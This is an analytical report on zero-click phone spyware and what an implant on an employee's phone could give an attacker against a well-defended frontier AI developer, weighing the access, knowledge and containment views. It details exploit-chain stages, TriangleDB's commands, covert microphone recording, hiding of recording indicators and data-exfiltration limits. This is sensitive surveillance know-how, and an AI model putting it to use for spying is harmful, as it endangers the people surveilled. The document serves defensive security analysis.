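# What a zero-click phone implant yields against a well-defended organization

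## How a phone is taken over without a click, and what an AI developer protects

Phone spyware copies what a phone stores, along with what its microphone, camera and location sensors pick up, and sends it to someone other than the owner. The best-known product is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. NSO describes it as a tool against crime and terrorism, but governments have also used it against journalists, lawyers and political opponents. Early versions required the target to tap a link in a text message. A zero-click exploit takes over the device without the owner tapping or opening anything. The spyware that then runs on the phone and reports to its operator is called an implant.

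*Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes a recent example. Apple sent a member of Serbia's student protest movement a threat notification, which warns a user that mercenary spyware (the kind that companies sell to governments) has probably targeted them. Citizen Lab then examined the activist's iPhone and found that Pegasus had got in through Apple's iMessage service around the turn of the year. The infection would have been invisible to the owner.

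Attackers can infect phones through web pages as well as messages. *Hackers are turning web browsing into a spyware trap* (Sabin, 2026) reported in October that attackers were infecting iPhones through online advertisements, without the owner tapping a malicious link. Two weeks later, *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign* (Antoniuk, 2026) described a group that researchers tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group had planted code on legitimate websites, including that of a large US trade association, and took passwords, messages and emails from vulnerable phones, in some cases without a click. These web attacks require the owner to visit a page, whereas an attack by message requires only a phone that receives messages.

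### From an invisible message to a running implant

Investigators seldom recover a whole attack. Securelist, the research site of the Moscow security firm Kaspersky, describes a 2021 case in which analysts found a malicious iMessage attachment in phone backups but could not get the next piece of code because the server that had supplied it was no longer reachable. Kaspersky's staff were later among the victims of a campaign the company named Operation Triangulation. It spent about half a year collecting the stages of that attack, and its findings are probably the best public guide to the order of events.

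Before a phone can show a message, it has to decode any attachment, so its code for handling images, fonts or sound processes data that a stranger chose. If that code has a flaw, a malformed attachment can make the phone run the attacker's instructions. In the Triangulation attack, the attachment came in an iMessage that never appeared on the screen.

This first foothold is of little use by itself, because phones run each app in a sandbox, a walled-off space from which it cannot normally read other apps' data. The attacker needs another flaw to escape the sandbox, and usually one more in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program may do. An exploit chain is a set of flaws used in sequence to get from a first foothold to full control.

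Triangulation's chain used four flaws then unknown to Apple. According to the account quoted in Schneier's *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days*, an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw has full control on most platforms. Apple had added a hardware protection meant to hold even after someone had tampered with the kernel's memory, but one of the four flaws defeated it. Other chains are shorter. Google Project Zero (2026), Google's team for finding unknown flaws, went from a zero-click attack on a Dolby media decoder to the kernel of a Pixel phone and was struck by how few bugs it took. Pixels since the Pixel 8 have a hardware feature that makes memory flaws harder to exploit, but it is off unless the owner opts into a special protection mode.

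The Triangulation attackers screened phones twice before sending their implant, according to Securelist. The checks were meant to keep valuable exploits off security researchers' phones. The first exploit silently opened a web page whose script gathered details of the device and sent them to the attackers' server, which could then stop the attack. Later, a small program collected the owner's username, phone number and list of installed apps, and deleted traces of the malicious message. The server delivered the implant, which Kaspersky named TriangleDB, only after this second check.

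Once running, the implant used encrypted web requests to contact its command server, the operator's computer that sends orders to the implant and receives the data it collects. At intervals the implant sent a short message identifying the phone, and the server replied with commands. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, lists the same sequence of message, exploits, checks and implant, and still describes the people behind the attack as unidentified.

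TriangleDB was a non-persistent implant, meaning that it ran only in the phone's memory and a restart removed it. To regain access, the attackers had to deliver the whole exploit chain again, which is called reinfection. An attacker may instead copy the phone's stored data within minutes and leave, which is called hit-and-run theft. This requires much the same initial access as an implant, but the attacker gets only the data stored on the phone at that time, not ongoing surveillance.

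### Why encrypted apps do not help on an infected phone

Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles a message and the recipient's phone unscrambles it, so neither the company running the service nor anyone with access to the network in between can read it.

End-to-end encryption protects a message in transit, but the app has to decrypt it on the phone to display it, and has to keep a copy to show it again later. If the app encrypts that copy, it also needs access to the key on the same phone. An attacker who controls the operating system can target the app's files, its memory or the image on the screen, and can record a call from the microphone before the app encrypts it, all without breaking the encryption.

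Kaspersky recovered Triangulation modules that took WhatsApp, Telegram and text messages, and modules that queried SQLite databases, where many iPhone apps keep their data. According to Citizen Lab, a Pegasus operator can do anything the user can do, including reading encrypted messages.

A locked phone limits what an implant can read, because some of its data is encrypted under keys that become available only when the owner unlocks it. TriangleDB therefore monitored the lock state and waited for the owner to unlock the phone before copying the keychain, the iPhone's encrypted store of passwords, keys and certificates. This delay is short if the phone is in daily use.

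### How staff prove who they are

A phone holds conversations and is often part of how its owner signs in at work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts proofs of identity into three types: something you know, something you have and something you are. Its *Glossary* defines multi-factor authentication as requiring more than one of these types.

A password is something the user knows. A one-time code is a short-lived number, sent by text or generated by an app, that the user enters as a second proof. It counts as something the user has because it shows that they hold the phone. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires codes sent by a service to have at least six digits and expire after ten minutes. With push approval, the service sends a request to an app on the phone, and the user confirms it there. NIST no longer accepts push approval in which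 the user only compares two numbers and taps "approve", because attackers had learned to send repeated requests until a tired user gave in. The user must now transfer a code from one device to the other.

After a successful sign-in, the service issues a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user signed in so they don't have to repeat the process for every page. Anyone who holds the token may not need a password or code.

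A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key. The service sends a fresh challenge, and the device uses the key to compute the answer without sending the key. Some passkeys sync across the owner's devices, while others stay on one. A security key is a separate device, often the size of a USB stick, that holds a sign-in key and works only when touched.

The last item, a device check, is a rule that grants access only from a computer or phone the organization has registered and judged healthy, for example because its disk is encrypted and its software is up to date. Someone with the right password still can't get in from a laptop that fails the check.

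NIST classifies passwords and one-time codes as not phishing-resistant, meaning a user can be tricked into giving them to a fake site. An implant is already on the phone, so a method that defeats one of these threats may do less against the other.

### What "well defended" means here

In this report, a well-defended organization has five defenses. Staff work on laptops that the organization manages, so it can enforce encryption and updates and wipe a lost machine remotely. Signing in requires more than a password and includes a check of the device. Each person's access depends on their role, so an engineer on the billing system cannot open the training code. The most sensitive work happens on separate systems, so an attacker who breaks into the office network does not get direct access to it. The organization also monitors all of this with software that raises an alert when, for example,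 an account starts copying research files it has never opened before.

All five are ordinary, and they appear in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND that drew on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. They fall within the first three of the study's five security levels.

Staff often carry personal phones that the organization does not manage and cannot inspect. The RAND benchmarks bar personally owned devices from AI research work at the third level, but they keep phones out of sensitive research areas only at the fourth. A company that meets the third level could therefore block employees' own phones from connecting to its research systems and still have one lying on the table while two researchers discuss a training run.

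### What a frontier AI developer has to lose

A frontier AI developer builds the most capable AI models. Its most obvious asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, given suitable hardware, without having paid to train it. RAND called the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work in its 2024 report on protecting them. The weights are a discrete and very large digital object, which helps the defender because a company can keep them on a few guarded servers and nobody can pass them on in conversation.

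Algorithmic insights are the know-how behind a model, such as training methods, experimental results and research plans. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, better methods alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 2^(12/8), or nearly three, each year. Stolen insights can be worth as much as stolen weights or more, because they can improve every model the thief trains afterwards instead of providing just one. To use them, the thief needs chips, data and engineers, or a buyer who has them.

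Insights are also much harder to protect. A training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, each of which can be stolen from in a different way. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, but some of the most valuable ideas are very compact. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

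Source code contains many of the insights in working form and shows how the company's systems fit together. Plans cover what the company will train or release next and when, and the deals it is negotiating. A rival or a foreign government could use the plans without any technical skill.

An AI developer also protects information about its people: who works on what, who has access to which systems, and who is in debt, unhappy or about to leave. An attacker would need this information to choose an employee to bribe, blackmail or befriend. The experts in the RAND study rated such approaches as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability.

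These assets are not equally exposed to a hacked phone. The weights should never be on one, but conversations about research results, messages about a colleague's troubles and sign-in codes may well be. How much of what a phone holds, picks up or unlocks gets an attacker past the defences of a well-run organization?

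## Three views of what a hacked staff phone is worth

People who work on phone security and AI security hold three broad views of what a hacked staff phone is worth. Mobile security companies argue that it lets an attacker into the organization's systems (the access view). Research on AI secrets suggests that the attacker gains most from what they hear and read on the phone itself (the knowledge view). AI developers' accounts of their own defenses imply that a well-built organization can lose control of a phone without losing much else (the containment view).

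Only the access view has advocates who argue it in full. The other two have to be pieced together from several sources. The views are also compatible, since a hacked phone could expose a company's launch plans without helping an attacker reach its model weights.

### The access view: a hacked phone opens the organization

iVerify's *Beyond MDM*, a white paper from a company that makes security software for phones, starts from what people keep on them. A phone receives one-time codes, runs the apps that generate codes, and often holds a password manager. It is usually signed in to work email and chat already. iVerify concludes that the phone holds the "keys to the kingdom". An attacker who controls the phone may therefore find the password and the second proof in one place.

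iVerify argues that it matters little whose phone is hacked, because an administrative assistant's phone reaches the same corporate email and Slack channels as a senior executive's and holds the same kind of session tokens. An attacker might gain more from an IT administrator's phone than from the chief executive's. If iVerify is right, a company can't protect itself by securing only a dozen important people's phones, because every phone with access to its accounts is a possible way in.

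The other half of the argument is that security teams cannot see inside phones. Many companies rely on mobile device management (the MDM of the title), software that can require a passcode, push settings to a phone or wipe it if the owner loses it. iVerify compares this to having a lock on the door but no alarm. In *The Industrialization of Mobile Exploitation Has Begun*, Rosen, iVerify's chief information security officer, explains that an alarm is hard to fit because phones give security software little information about running processes, keep restricted logs and offer few ways to look deeper. Two iPhone exploit kits that researchers disclosed in early 2026, Coruna and DarkSword, run inside the phone's legitimate processes, so there is no malicious app to find.

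According to iVerify, an infected phone can be fully patched and report that it is healthy while it holds live session tokens and is signed in to email, cloud apps and administrators' portals. A device check that admits only healthy phones will therefore admit an infected one if it relies on the phone's own report.

*The Sword Has Been Drawn* (2026), by Lookout, another mobile security company, argues that a hit-and-run kit such as DarkSword does its damage before a security team can begin to respond. It says that one compromised device can expose credentials and open the way to "lateral movement" across the whole network, meaning that the attacker uses one foothold to reach other machines. In another post, Lookout (2026) wrote that the enterprise perimeter, the boundary a company has to defend, has shifted to mobile devices.

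Shaheen, Shively and colleagues (2026) make part of this case in *New iOS Exploit "DarkSword" and a New Era of Mobile Security*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight. They warn that a single compromised device can create significant legal exposure because a phone gives access to so many kinds of regulated data. The company may have to report a breach even if the employee owns the phone. They advise companies to treat phones as critical equipment when planning security. Their claim is about liability, and they don't argue that an attacker can get from the phone into the company's network.

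In June 2025, iVerify (2025) reported very rare crashes on iPhones belonging to people affiliated with AI companies, political campaigns, media organizations and governments. It associates this type of crash with zero-click attacks through iMessage. iVerify believed that an attacker had targeted six phones and that two of them showed clear signs of successful exploitation, but said its evidence fell short of proof. According to a summary by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, Apple denied that anyone had exploited the flaw behind the crashes.

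iVerify and Lookout sell the remedy they recommend. Both end their warnings by inviting the reader to book a demonstration of software that detects attacks on phones, and Holland & Knight offers its services at the end of its alert. The two security companies also know these attacks at first hand: they worked with Google's threat researchers on the public disclosure of DarkSword.

### The knowledge view: the main yield is what people say and write

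An attacker may not need to enter any company system. If they want a research result, a release date or the name of an employee with money troubles, hearing it through the phone's microphone or reading it in a message is enough. The organization monitors its own accounts and servers, which an attacker who only listens never touches. Stronger sign-in doesn't help because the attacker isn't signing in to anything.

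Nobody seems to have made this argument about phones as a whole, but its main premise, that a company can keep its weights but not its insights on a few guarded servers, comes from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. According to the RAND study, this makes eavesdropping a high-priority threat to insights, whereas in stealing weights it is at most one step in a far more complicated operation. The study lists 44 ways to steal insights, including eavesdropping and surveillance through access to other devices. It does not single out hacked phones as the main danger, however, and the experts consulted for it worried most about human intelligence, meaning spies who recruit or pressure staff or coax information out of them.

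A second premise is that staff talk and write near their phones. Encrypted apps don't protect those conversations once an attacker controls the device. The microphone also picks up people who aren't using the phone, so its owner doesn't have to know the secret and may only need to be in the meeting where it is discussed.

A recent criminal case suggests that someone thought confidential meetings were worth recording. *OpenAI's Kazoo-Grade Spying Incident* (Uren, 2026) reports that the US Department of Justice alleges an OpenAI engineer hid a recording device, a small circuit board that sells for $13.90, in an executive conference room by plugging it into a television. The department says staff used the room for "highly confidential" technical, commercial and strategic discussions. A phone implant would spare a spy from having to enter the room and leave behind a device that someone could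 find, because an employee with an infected phone unknowingly carries the microphone in and out.

The last premise is that many people inside a company know a great deal. People familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work. Each person who knows a result adds a phone worth hacking. If only four people know it, the attacker has to get into one of their phones, but if a thousand people can look it up and talk about it, the attacker can start with whichever of the thousand phones is easiest to hack.

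The sources for this view have less commercial interest in it. RAND began its study on its own initiative and paid for it from operating income, gifts and philanthropic grants. The people who described OpenAI's practices spoke anonymously, and the employees whose warnings they recounted had argued internally for tighter security.

### The containment view: a well-built organization limits the loss

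People who hold this view can accept that attackers will sometimes take over a staff phone, even without anyone noticing. They argue that the organization has set up its systems so that the phone alone won't get attackers what they want.

Suppose an attacker copies an engineer's work password from an infected phone. The sign-in page also asks for a security key, which the engineer keeps on a keyring or plugged into a laptop. If the attacker gets past that, the device check still refuses the request because it comes from a computer the company never registered. Even if the attacker reads the engineer's email, that account doesn't give access to the systems that hold the most sensitive research. Copying the weights would also require a colleague's approval and leave a log entry. The attacker has to get through all of these barriers, so none has to be perfect, and each failed attempt gives the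 defenders a chance to notice.

No AI developer has published this argument in full as an answer to phone spyware, but OpenAI has published several parts of it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes layers of control over networks, devices and staff. For unreleased model weights, it lists encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person and detailed logging. It also describes a rate limit for staff who use a model's parameters through an interface. In a 2025 document on its work with governments, OpenAI also mentioned hardware-backed security and a "zero-trust architecture", in which systems check every request instead of trusting whatever is already on the company network.

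OpenAI described some of these arrangements in 2024. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, the company gave researchers only the access they needed, for a limited time. It also restricted outgoing traffic around unreleased weights, so that anyone who reached them would still have trouble sending them out. More recently, AsiaOne reported that OpenAI responded to the complaints about its code by saying that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain the weights.

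Yubico, which makes and sells YubiKey security keys, says that OpenAI uses them internally to protect employees and infrastructure from phishing. The framework's list of protections for weights, which OpenAI calls non-exhaustive, does not mention registered devices. The claim that staff can sign in only from a machine the company has registered is based on the general logic of zero trust and device controls, not on a statement by OpenAI.

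OpenAI has explained its reasoning most clearly for its customers' accounts. With *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), the company launched an optional setting for people at higher risk of attack, such as journalists and dissidents. The setting turns off password sign-in and requires a passkey or a security key. It blocks account recovery by email or text message, because an attacker who controls someone's email or phone number could otherwise reset the account and avoid the stronger sign-in. It also shortens sessions in case an attacker has compromised a device or an active session. Each measure reduces what an attacker could do with a phone's contents, although the measures protect ChatGPT users and not necessarily OpenAI's staff.

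Organizations can contain knowledge as well as computers. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes a policy of "information tenting", which limits who at OpenAI can see sensitive algorithms and who can discuss projects in shared spaces. Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI walls off parts of its offices and that Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building other staff cannot enter. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. These measures come closest to answering the knowledge view, because a phone picks up a secret only if someone near it knows the secret and mentions it.

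The RAND study supplies the knowledge view's main premise, but it also supports containment. It matches five levels of defense to five classes of attacker. The third level should stop criminal groups and insiders, and the fourth should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. From the second level up, the study calls for progressively stricter limits on who knows what and which systems connect. It therefore makes sense for a company to judge its barriers by which attackers they can stop. A company that expects a foreign intelligence service to hack its employees' phones needs stronger barriers than a company that expects thieves to do so.

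AI developers have an interest in this view because they are describing their own defenses and want to reassure customers, investors and governments. They do not claim to be impenetrable. According to Constantin, Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join the company. Yubico, like iVerify and Lookout, recommends the kind of product it sells.

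### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact.

iVerify and Lookout think that most companies won't notice the intrusion. Yet Lookout also recommends that companies cut off a phone's access to sensitive resources when they suspect a compromise, which is a form of containment. It objects to access rules that rely on bad information. If the victim, Apple or the employer usually discovers the intrusion within days, the company can cancel sessions and change passwords, which makes the access view much weaker. Quick discovery weakens the knowledge view less, because the attacker keeps whatever they have already learned from conversations.

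The access view holds only if secrets taken from a phone also work on other devices. A password does, unless the service also requires something the thief lacks. A one-time code works only briefly. For session tokens and passkeys, the answer depends largely on whether the organization has tied them to one device.

How much staff reveal near their phones depends more on habits and office rules than on technology. An implant would collect little from a research team that leaves its phones outside the room and keeps technical talk off personal apps, but a lot from one that argues about training runs over Signal in the evening, however good the company's sign-in system is.

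Finally, an attacker may be able to control work systems from the phone itself. A stolen secret may be useless on the attacker's computer but still work on the phone it came from. Citizen Lab found that a Pegasus operator can do whatever the phone's user can do. If the phone is signed in to an administrator's portal, the attacker may be able to issue commands through it without moving any secret off the phone, and those commands would come from a device the company has registered and trusts. Coding agents, AI programs that write and run software on a user's instructions, raise the same problem. OpenAI's customers, for instance, can use one login for both ChatGPT and the company's coding agent, Codex. The containment view therefore depends on what the organization lets its staff do from a phone, as well as on how they sign in.

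## What an installed implant can collect

Whether an attacker wants to sign in to a company's systems or only to listen, they depend on what the implant can collect from the phone. The fullest public account is of TriangleDB, the iPhone implant used in Operation Triangulation. Kaspersky published the implant's complete list of commands on its Securelist site and later analyzed several of the extra programs that the attackers loaded through it. MITRE's catalogue entry *TriangleDB* (2025) lists the same main functions but cites only Kaspersky's research, so it does not confirm them independently.

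The evidence on other products is less complete. Researchers have recovered parts of some products' code, and know others mostly from sales documents or traces on victims' phones. Recovered code is the most reliable of these sources, although it shows only what an implant could do, not what its operators did on a particular phone. Most published details are about iPhones.

### TriangleDB's 24 commands

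Nine of TriangleDB's 24 commands only manage the implant and collect no data. They make it sleep, set how long it sleeps, move it to another command server, change its settings, remove it or extend its life beyond the default of 30 days.

Six commands find and read files. The operator can list a folder, check a file's size and dates, fetch one file, or fetch every file whose name fits a pattern. The operator can also have the implant watch a folder and upload matching files whenever they change, until another command ends the watch. Watching a folder gets the operator new documents soon after they arrive, without repeated searches of the phone.

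Four commands write or delete files and load extra programs, which Securelist calls modules. Two list and shut down the phone's running processes. The last three list the installed apps, copy the keychain and report the phone's location. The developers named many of these functions in database terms, calling folders "tables" and files "records", which is why Kaspersky's name for the implant includes "DB".

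None of TriangleDB's 24 commands records a meeting or picks out someone's WhatsApp chats. For that, the attackers sent modules, which the implant ran from memory. The modules saved their results in a folder for temporary files, and the attackers had set the implant to watch that folder and upload any file whose name matched one of six patterns. Securelist linked four of the patterns to location data, database extracts, microphone recordings and keychain entries. It could not tell what the other two were for, so the attackers may have taken kinds of data that nobody outside has identified.

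This modular design lets an attacker send the microphone module only to phones whose owners attend meetings the attacker wants to record. A researcher who captures the implant also won't necessarily get the modules. TriangleDB requested permission to use the camera, microphone, address book and Bluetooth, but its own code never used them. Securelist suspects that modules did. A published list of an implant's functions may therefore be incomplete.

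The code also contains an unused function labelled for macOS, which suggests that the same developers had a similar implant for Macs. That would matter to a company whose researchers work on Macs, but Securelist had found no trace of Triangulation on a Mac when it described the modules.

### Passwords and keys

When the owner unlocks the phone, TriangleDB copies four tables from the keychain's database: general passwords, internet passwords, cryptographic keys and certificates. The attackers also had a separate module for this, built largely on code from an existing keychain-viewing project. Securelist could not explain why they wanted both.

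Other implants copy the keychain too. Citizen Lab's *Sweet QuaDreams* (2023) analyzed iPhone spyware from QuaDream, an Israeli company that sold to governments and probably delivered the spyware through invisible calendar invitations. The spyware could copy and delete keychain entries, record calls, take pictures, track the phone and search its files.

The attacker gets a copy made at one moment, so if the owner changes a password the next day, the copy is out of date until the implant makes another.

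### Messages and other app data

Many chat apps keep their messages in SQLite databases. Each database is a single file arranged in tables, where a row might hold one message with its sender and time. An attacker who controls the operating system can search the database using SQL, the standard query language, and retrieve, for example, every message from one contact since Monday.

The Triangulation modules for WhatsApp, Telegram and text messages collected data by querying the apps' databases. According to Securelist, all the database modules shared the same code and differed in their queries, so supporting another app may have required little more than a new query. One module read the iPhone's own record of app use, so an attacker could learn when the owner normally uses the phone and what they do with it.

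More recent spyware makes this even easier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes three implants that attackers delivered with the DarkSword exploit kit, which infects iPhones through web pages. One of them, GHOSTSABER, belongs to the Turkish surveillance vendor PARS Defense. Its operators can run any query against any SQLite database on the phone, or upload all the files of a chosen app. This lets them target a company's chat app without a ready-made module, though they need some time to work out how the app organizes its data.

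How much an implant can collect from a chat app depends on what the app stores on the phone. A work chat app may keep recent conversations on the phone and fetch older ones from the company's server when the user scrolls back, so its files contain only part of the archive. Messages that the app has deleted will usually be missing too. But an implant that stays on the phone can copy a disappearing message before the timer runs out.

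An implant can also run inside the chat app instead of reading the app's files from outside. Lookout's 2016 *Technical Analysis of Pegasus Spyware* describes how Pegasus injected code into other processes and intercepted Skype, Telegram, WhatsApp and Viber. An implant inside the app can read messages as the app handles them, so the app's protection of its stored copy matters less.

Ten years later, attackers take a wider range of app data, but messages are still central. GHOSTBLADE, another of the DarkSword implants, collects data from iMessage, WhatsApp and Telegram, the call log, contacts, and an index of the owner's email. It also takes the calendar, notes, iCloud Drive files, browser history and cookies, and the names and passwords of saved Wi-Fi networks. For someone interested in a company, the calendar and notes may be as useful as the chats, since people use them to record who is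 meeting whom and what to say.

### Sound

Triangulation's microphone module, msu3h, records for three hours by default. The "3h" in its name probably refers to this, according to Securelist. The module starts only if the battery is more than 10% charged. It compresses the sound with Speex, a speech format, and encrypts it. It stops when the phone runs short of storage or, if the operator has chosen this option, when the screen comes on. Each recording includes a note of why it ended.

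The screen option suits a phone that lies on a table during a meeting. The module records while the owner ignores the phone and stops when they pick it up, when they would be most likely to notice something odd. Since 2020, iPhones have shown an orange dot at the top of the screen when an app uses the microphone and a green one when it uses the camera.

Some spyware, including Predator, hides the dots. The company Cytrox created Predator for iPhones and Android phones, and a network of firms linked to Intellexa now sells it. In *How Predator spyware defeats iOS recording indicators*, Avraham and Ke (2026) examined an iPhone sample for the security company Jamf. They found that Predator stops updates about sensor use from reaching the part of iOS that draws the dots, which hides both dots at once while the phone otherwise works normally. The attacker must already have full control of the phone,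 and Avraham and Ke report no new flaw in iOS.

Predator's module for recording internet calls doesn't hide the orange dot that shows the microphone is in use, so the operator has to turn on the separate hiding function beforehand. An unexplained dot is therefore still worth taking seriously, but the absence of a dot doesn't prove that the microphone is off.

Pegasus operators can time their recordings. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) draws on internal NSO documents released in WhatsApp's lawsuit against the company. The documents show a control panel with buttons to take a photo, capture the screen, turn on the microphone and locate the phone. Operators can also schedule the microphone to turn on when the target's calendar shows an important meeting. This helps considerably, because a phone that records all day will mostly pick up irrelevant sound, such as typing and traffic.

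Many of these documents date from around 2018, and some are sales and training material. NSO's marketing has not always been reliable. It told customers that Pegasus leaves no trace, but Amnesty International has found its traces on many phones. The account of the control panel is more credible because the documents include pictures of it and independent researchers have found most of the same functions in the code of competing products. Pegasus is still in use. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports with high confidence that someone used it to hack the phone of the University of Belgrade's rector this year.

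### Location

TriangleDB's location command returns the phone's coordinates, altitude, speed and direction of travel. By default it works only while the screen is off, though the operator can override this. The attackers also had a separate location module, which posed as a part of iOS that already had permission to use location services.

Satellite positioning often fails indoors, so the module also reads the identity of the phone's mobile network and current cell. Anyone with a map of cells can turn this into a rough position. In a city, that might be enough to show that an employee is at the office or has spent the afternoon near a competitor's, but not which meeting room they are in.

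An attacker can use a phone's location to decide when to collect other data. Zero Day's *Pegasus Spyware*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, describes a leaked brochure, apparently from 2016, in which NSO offered customers the option of recording only when the target reached a chosen place or communicated with a chosen phone number. Going by this description, an operator interested in one laboratory could start recording only when a researcher arrives at work.

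### Photos, the screen and the camera

People photograph whiteboards, slides and computer screens because it is quicker than taking notes. One Triangulation module searched the iPhone's photo database, which stores the results of the phone's image analysis. It extracted the names of recognized people, their estimated age and gender, and any text detected in the pictures.

The text is the more useful part for an attacker seeking research. A photo takes up several megabytes, while the words in it may take up a few hundred bytes, so an attacker can collect the text from thousands of photos without transferring much data. They can then search it for a project's name and use TriangleDB's file commands to fetch the few photos that mention it. Text recognition software reads printed slides better than hurried handwriting, and it interprets diagrams poorly. The search might therefore miss a whiteboard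 covered in arrows, although an attacker could still find the photo by looking through the images on the phone.

GHOSTSABER can upload thumbnails from the Photos app for a chosen period. GHOSTBLADE collects information about photos, including hidden ones, and the owner's saved screenshots. GHOSTKNIFE, another DarkSword implant, takes screenshots itself, as Pegasus does. Such screenshots can show an attacker content that the phone displays but doesn't keep, such as a document that opens in a browser and leaves no file behind.

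Camera access is less well documented. Securelist described no camera module for TriangleDB, and the permission the implant requested only suggests that one existed. The evidence for QuaDream is better because Citizen Lab found code that takes pictures with the front or back camera.

TechRadar's *Predator malware might be worse than previously though* covered an early analysis of Predator, in which researchers found functions for recording calls and copying chats. They also believed, but could not confirm, that Predator could track a phone, use its camera and make the phone look switched off. Avraham and Ke later found the camera function in the iPhone sample. Instead of a fake shutdown, they found that the sample hides the iPhone's recording indicator dots, which is harder to notice because the phone keeps working.

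A phone's camera is probably less useful to a spy than its microphone. It captures nothing from inside a pocket, and on a table it captures the ceiling. It is most likely to capture something when the owner is holding the phone, and then it usually captures the owner's face.

### How much the products differ

Some implants collect from only part of a phone. Graphite, sold by Paragon Solutions, reportedly gives access to messaging apps but not to the whole device. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) offers some support for this. It examined the Android phones of three people in Italy whom WhatsApp had warned, and found traces of Graphite on two. The spyware had loaded itself into WhatsApp. On one phone it had also got into two other apps, including a popular messaging app, and had left traces on seven dates between late December 2024 and the end of January 2025.

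A mistake by Paragon suggests that Graphite can collect a wider range of data. In February 2026 the company's general counsel posted a picture on LinkedIn that showed a Graphite control panel. According to Cyber Security News' *Israeli Spyware Firm Exposes Paragon Spyware Control Panel on LinkedIn*, the panel displayed a Czech phone number, interception logs from the previous day and tools for monitoring encrypted apps. In a post reproduced by HEAL Security, Jurre van Bergen, the researcher who spotted the picture, listed "Apps, Accounts, media on the phone" among its contents. This could mean either that Graphite collects photos and account details from all over the phone or that it displays the pictures people have sent each other in chats, and one image of a control panel doesn't settle which.

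The difference may not matter much to an organization whose staff talk about work in WhatsApp or Signal. Messaging apps also tend to have permission to use the microphone, camera and photo library, and spyware running inside such an app may be able to use the same permissions.

The DarkSword implants differ in how long they keep collecting. GHOSTBLADE, which a suspected Russian espionage group used against visitors to Ukrainian websites, takes its long list of data but does not run continuously and cannot record sound. A company whose employee's phone was infected would lose what was on the phone that day, perhaps including years of messages, but not what people said in later meetings. GHOSTKNIFE can record through the microphone. The GHOSTSABER sample that Google's researchers obtained mentions commands for recording sound, taking screenshots and reporting location, but does not include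 the code to carry them out. The researchers suspect that a further module supplies it.

Spyware can collect a good deal without any exploit chain if the owner cooperates. Osservatorio Nessuno's *UltraMob* (November 2026) described an Italian spyware product, also called UltraMob, that its operators spread through fake support pages for mobile networks and an app on Apple's App Store. One fake page imitated a hospital's medical records site and presented the permissions the spyware needed as consent to share medical data. Holt's *A spyware app was reportedly on the App Store for six months* (2026) reported that UltraMob could access the microphone, photos, videos and WhatsApp chats on an iPhone. Training staff to be suspicious of strange apps should help against UltraMob, but not against a zero-click exploit.

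| Data | Condition for collection | Documented example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats and text messages | The app still stores them on the phone | Triangulation modules for WhatsApp, Telegram and text messages | Securelist |
| Passwords, keys and certificates | The owner unlocks the phone | TriangleDB's keychain command | Securelist |
| Conversations near the phone | Battery above 10% and enough free storage; screen off if the operator chooses | Triangulation's msu3h module | Securelist |
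| Phone calls | The owner makes or receives a call | QuaDream's implant | Citizen Lab |
| Internet calls | The owner uses a calling app | Predator's call-recording module | Avraham and Ke |
| Location | A satellite signal or a mobile network | Triangulation's location module | Securelist |
| Text inside photos | The phone has already recognized the text | Triangulation's photo module | Securelist |
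| New pictures | The camera has a view of something | QuaDream's implant, with either camera | Citizen Lab |
| Screen contents | The owner has something open | GHOSTKNIFE's screenshots | Google Threat Intelligence Group |

### Limits on collection

An implant uses the phone's battery, storage and data connection, and the owner may notice if it uses too much of any of them. *Manual Pegasus*, a copy of NSO's product description on a document-sharing site, states that Pegasus stops sending data when the battery falls below 5% and resumes after the owner recharges the phone. Pegasus also restricts sending while the phone is roaming abroad, and according to Zetter, it then waits for Wi-Fi if using the mobile network could be expensive. TriangleDB has a similar option that lets the operator restrict uploads of file contents from watched folders to Wi-Fi.

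These rules mostly delay the attacker. Pegasus keeps unsent data in a hidden store on the phone. According to the brochure that Zero Day describes, this store is limited to 5% of the phone's free space, or 50 megabytes on a phone with 1 gigabyte free. When the store is full, Pegasus deletes the oldest data. If an employee spends a week abroad without Wi-Fi, the attacker might therefore lose data from the beginning of the trip.

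How soon the store fills depends on the type of data. Speech compressed to 8 kilobits per second, a rate that Speex supports, takes up 1 kilobyte per second, so a three-hour recording comes to about 11 megabytes, and 50 megabytes would hold nearly 14 hours. The same space would hold 250,000 text messages if they average 200 bytes, but only 12 photos of 4 megabytes each. A phone with 50 gigabytes free would have fifty times as much room, but the proportions would be the same, and they explain why NSO's product description favors sending text wherever possible.

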